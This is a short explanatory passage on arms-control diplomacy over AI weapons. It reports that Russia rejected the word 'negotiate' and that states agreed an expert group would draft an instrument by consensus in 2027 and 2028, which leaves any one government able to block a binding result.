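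Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead that an expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after it is drafted. That decision also needs consensus, so one government could still block a binding instrument.
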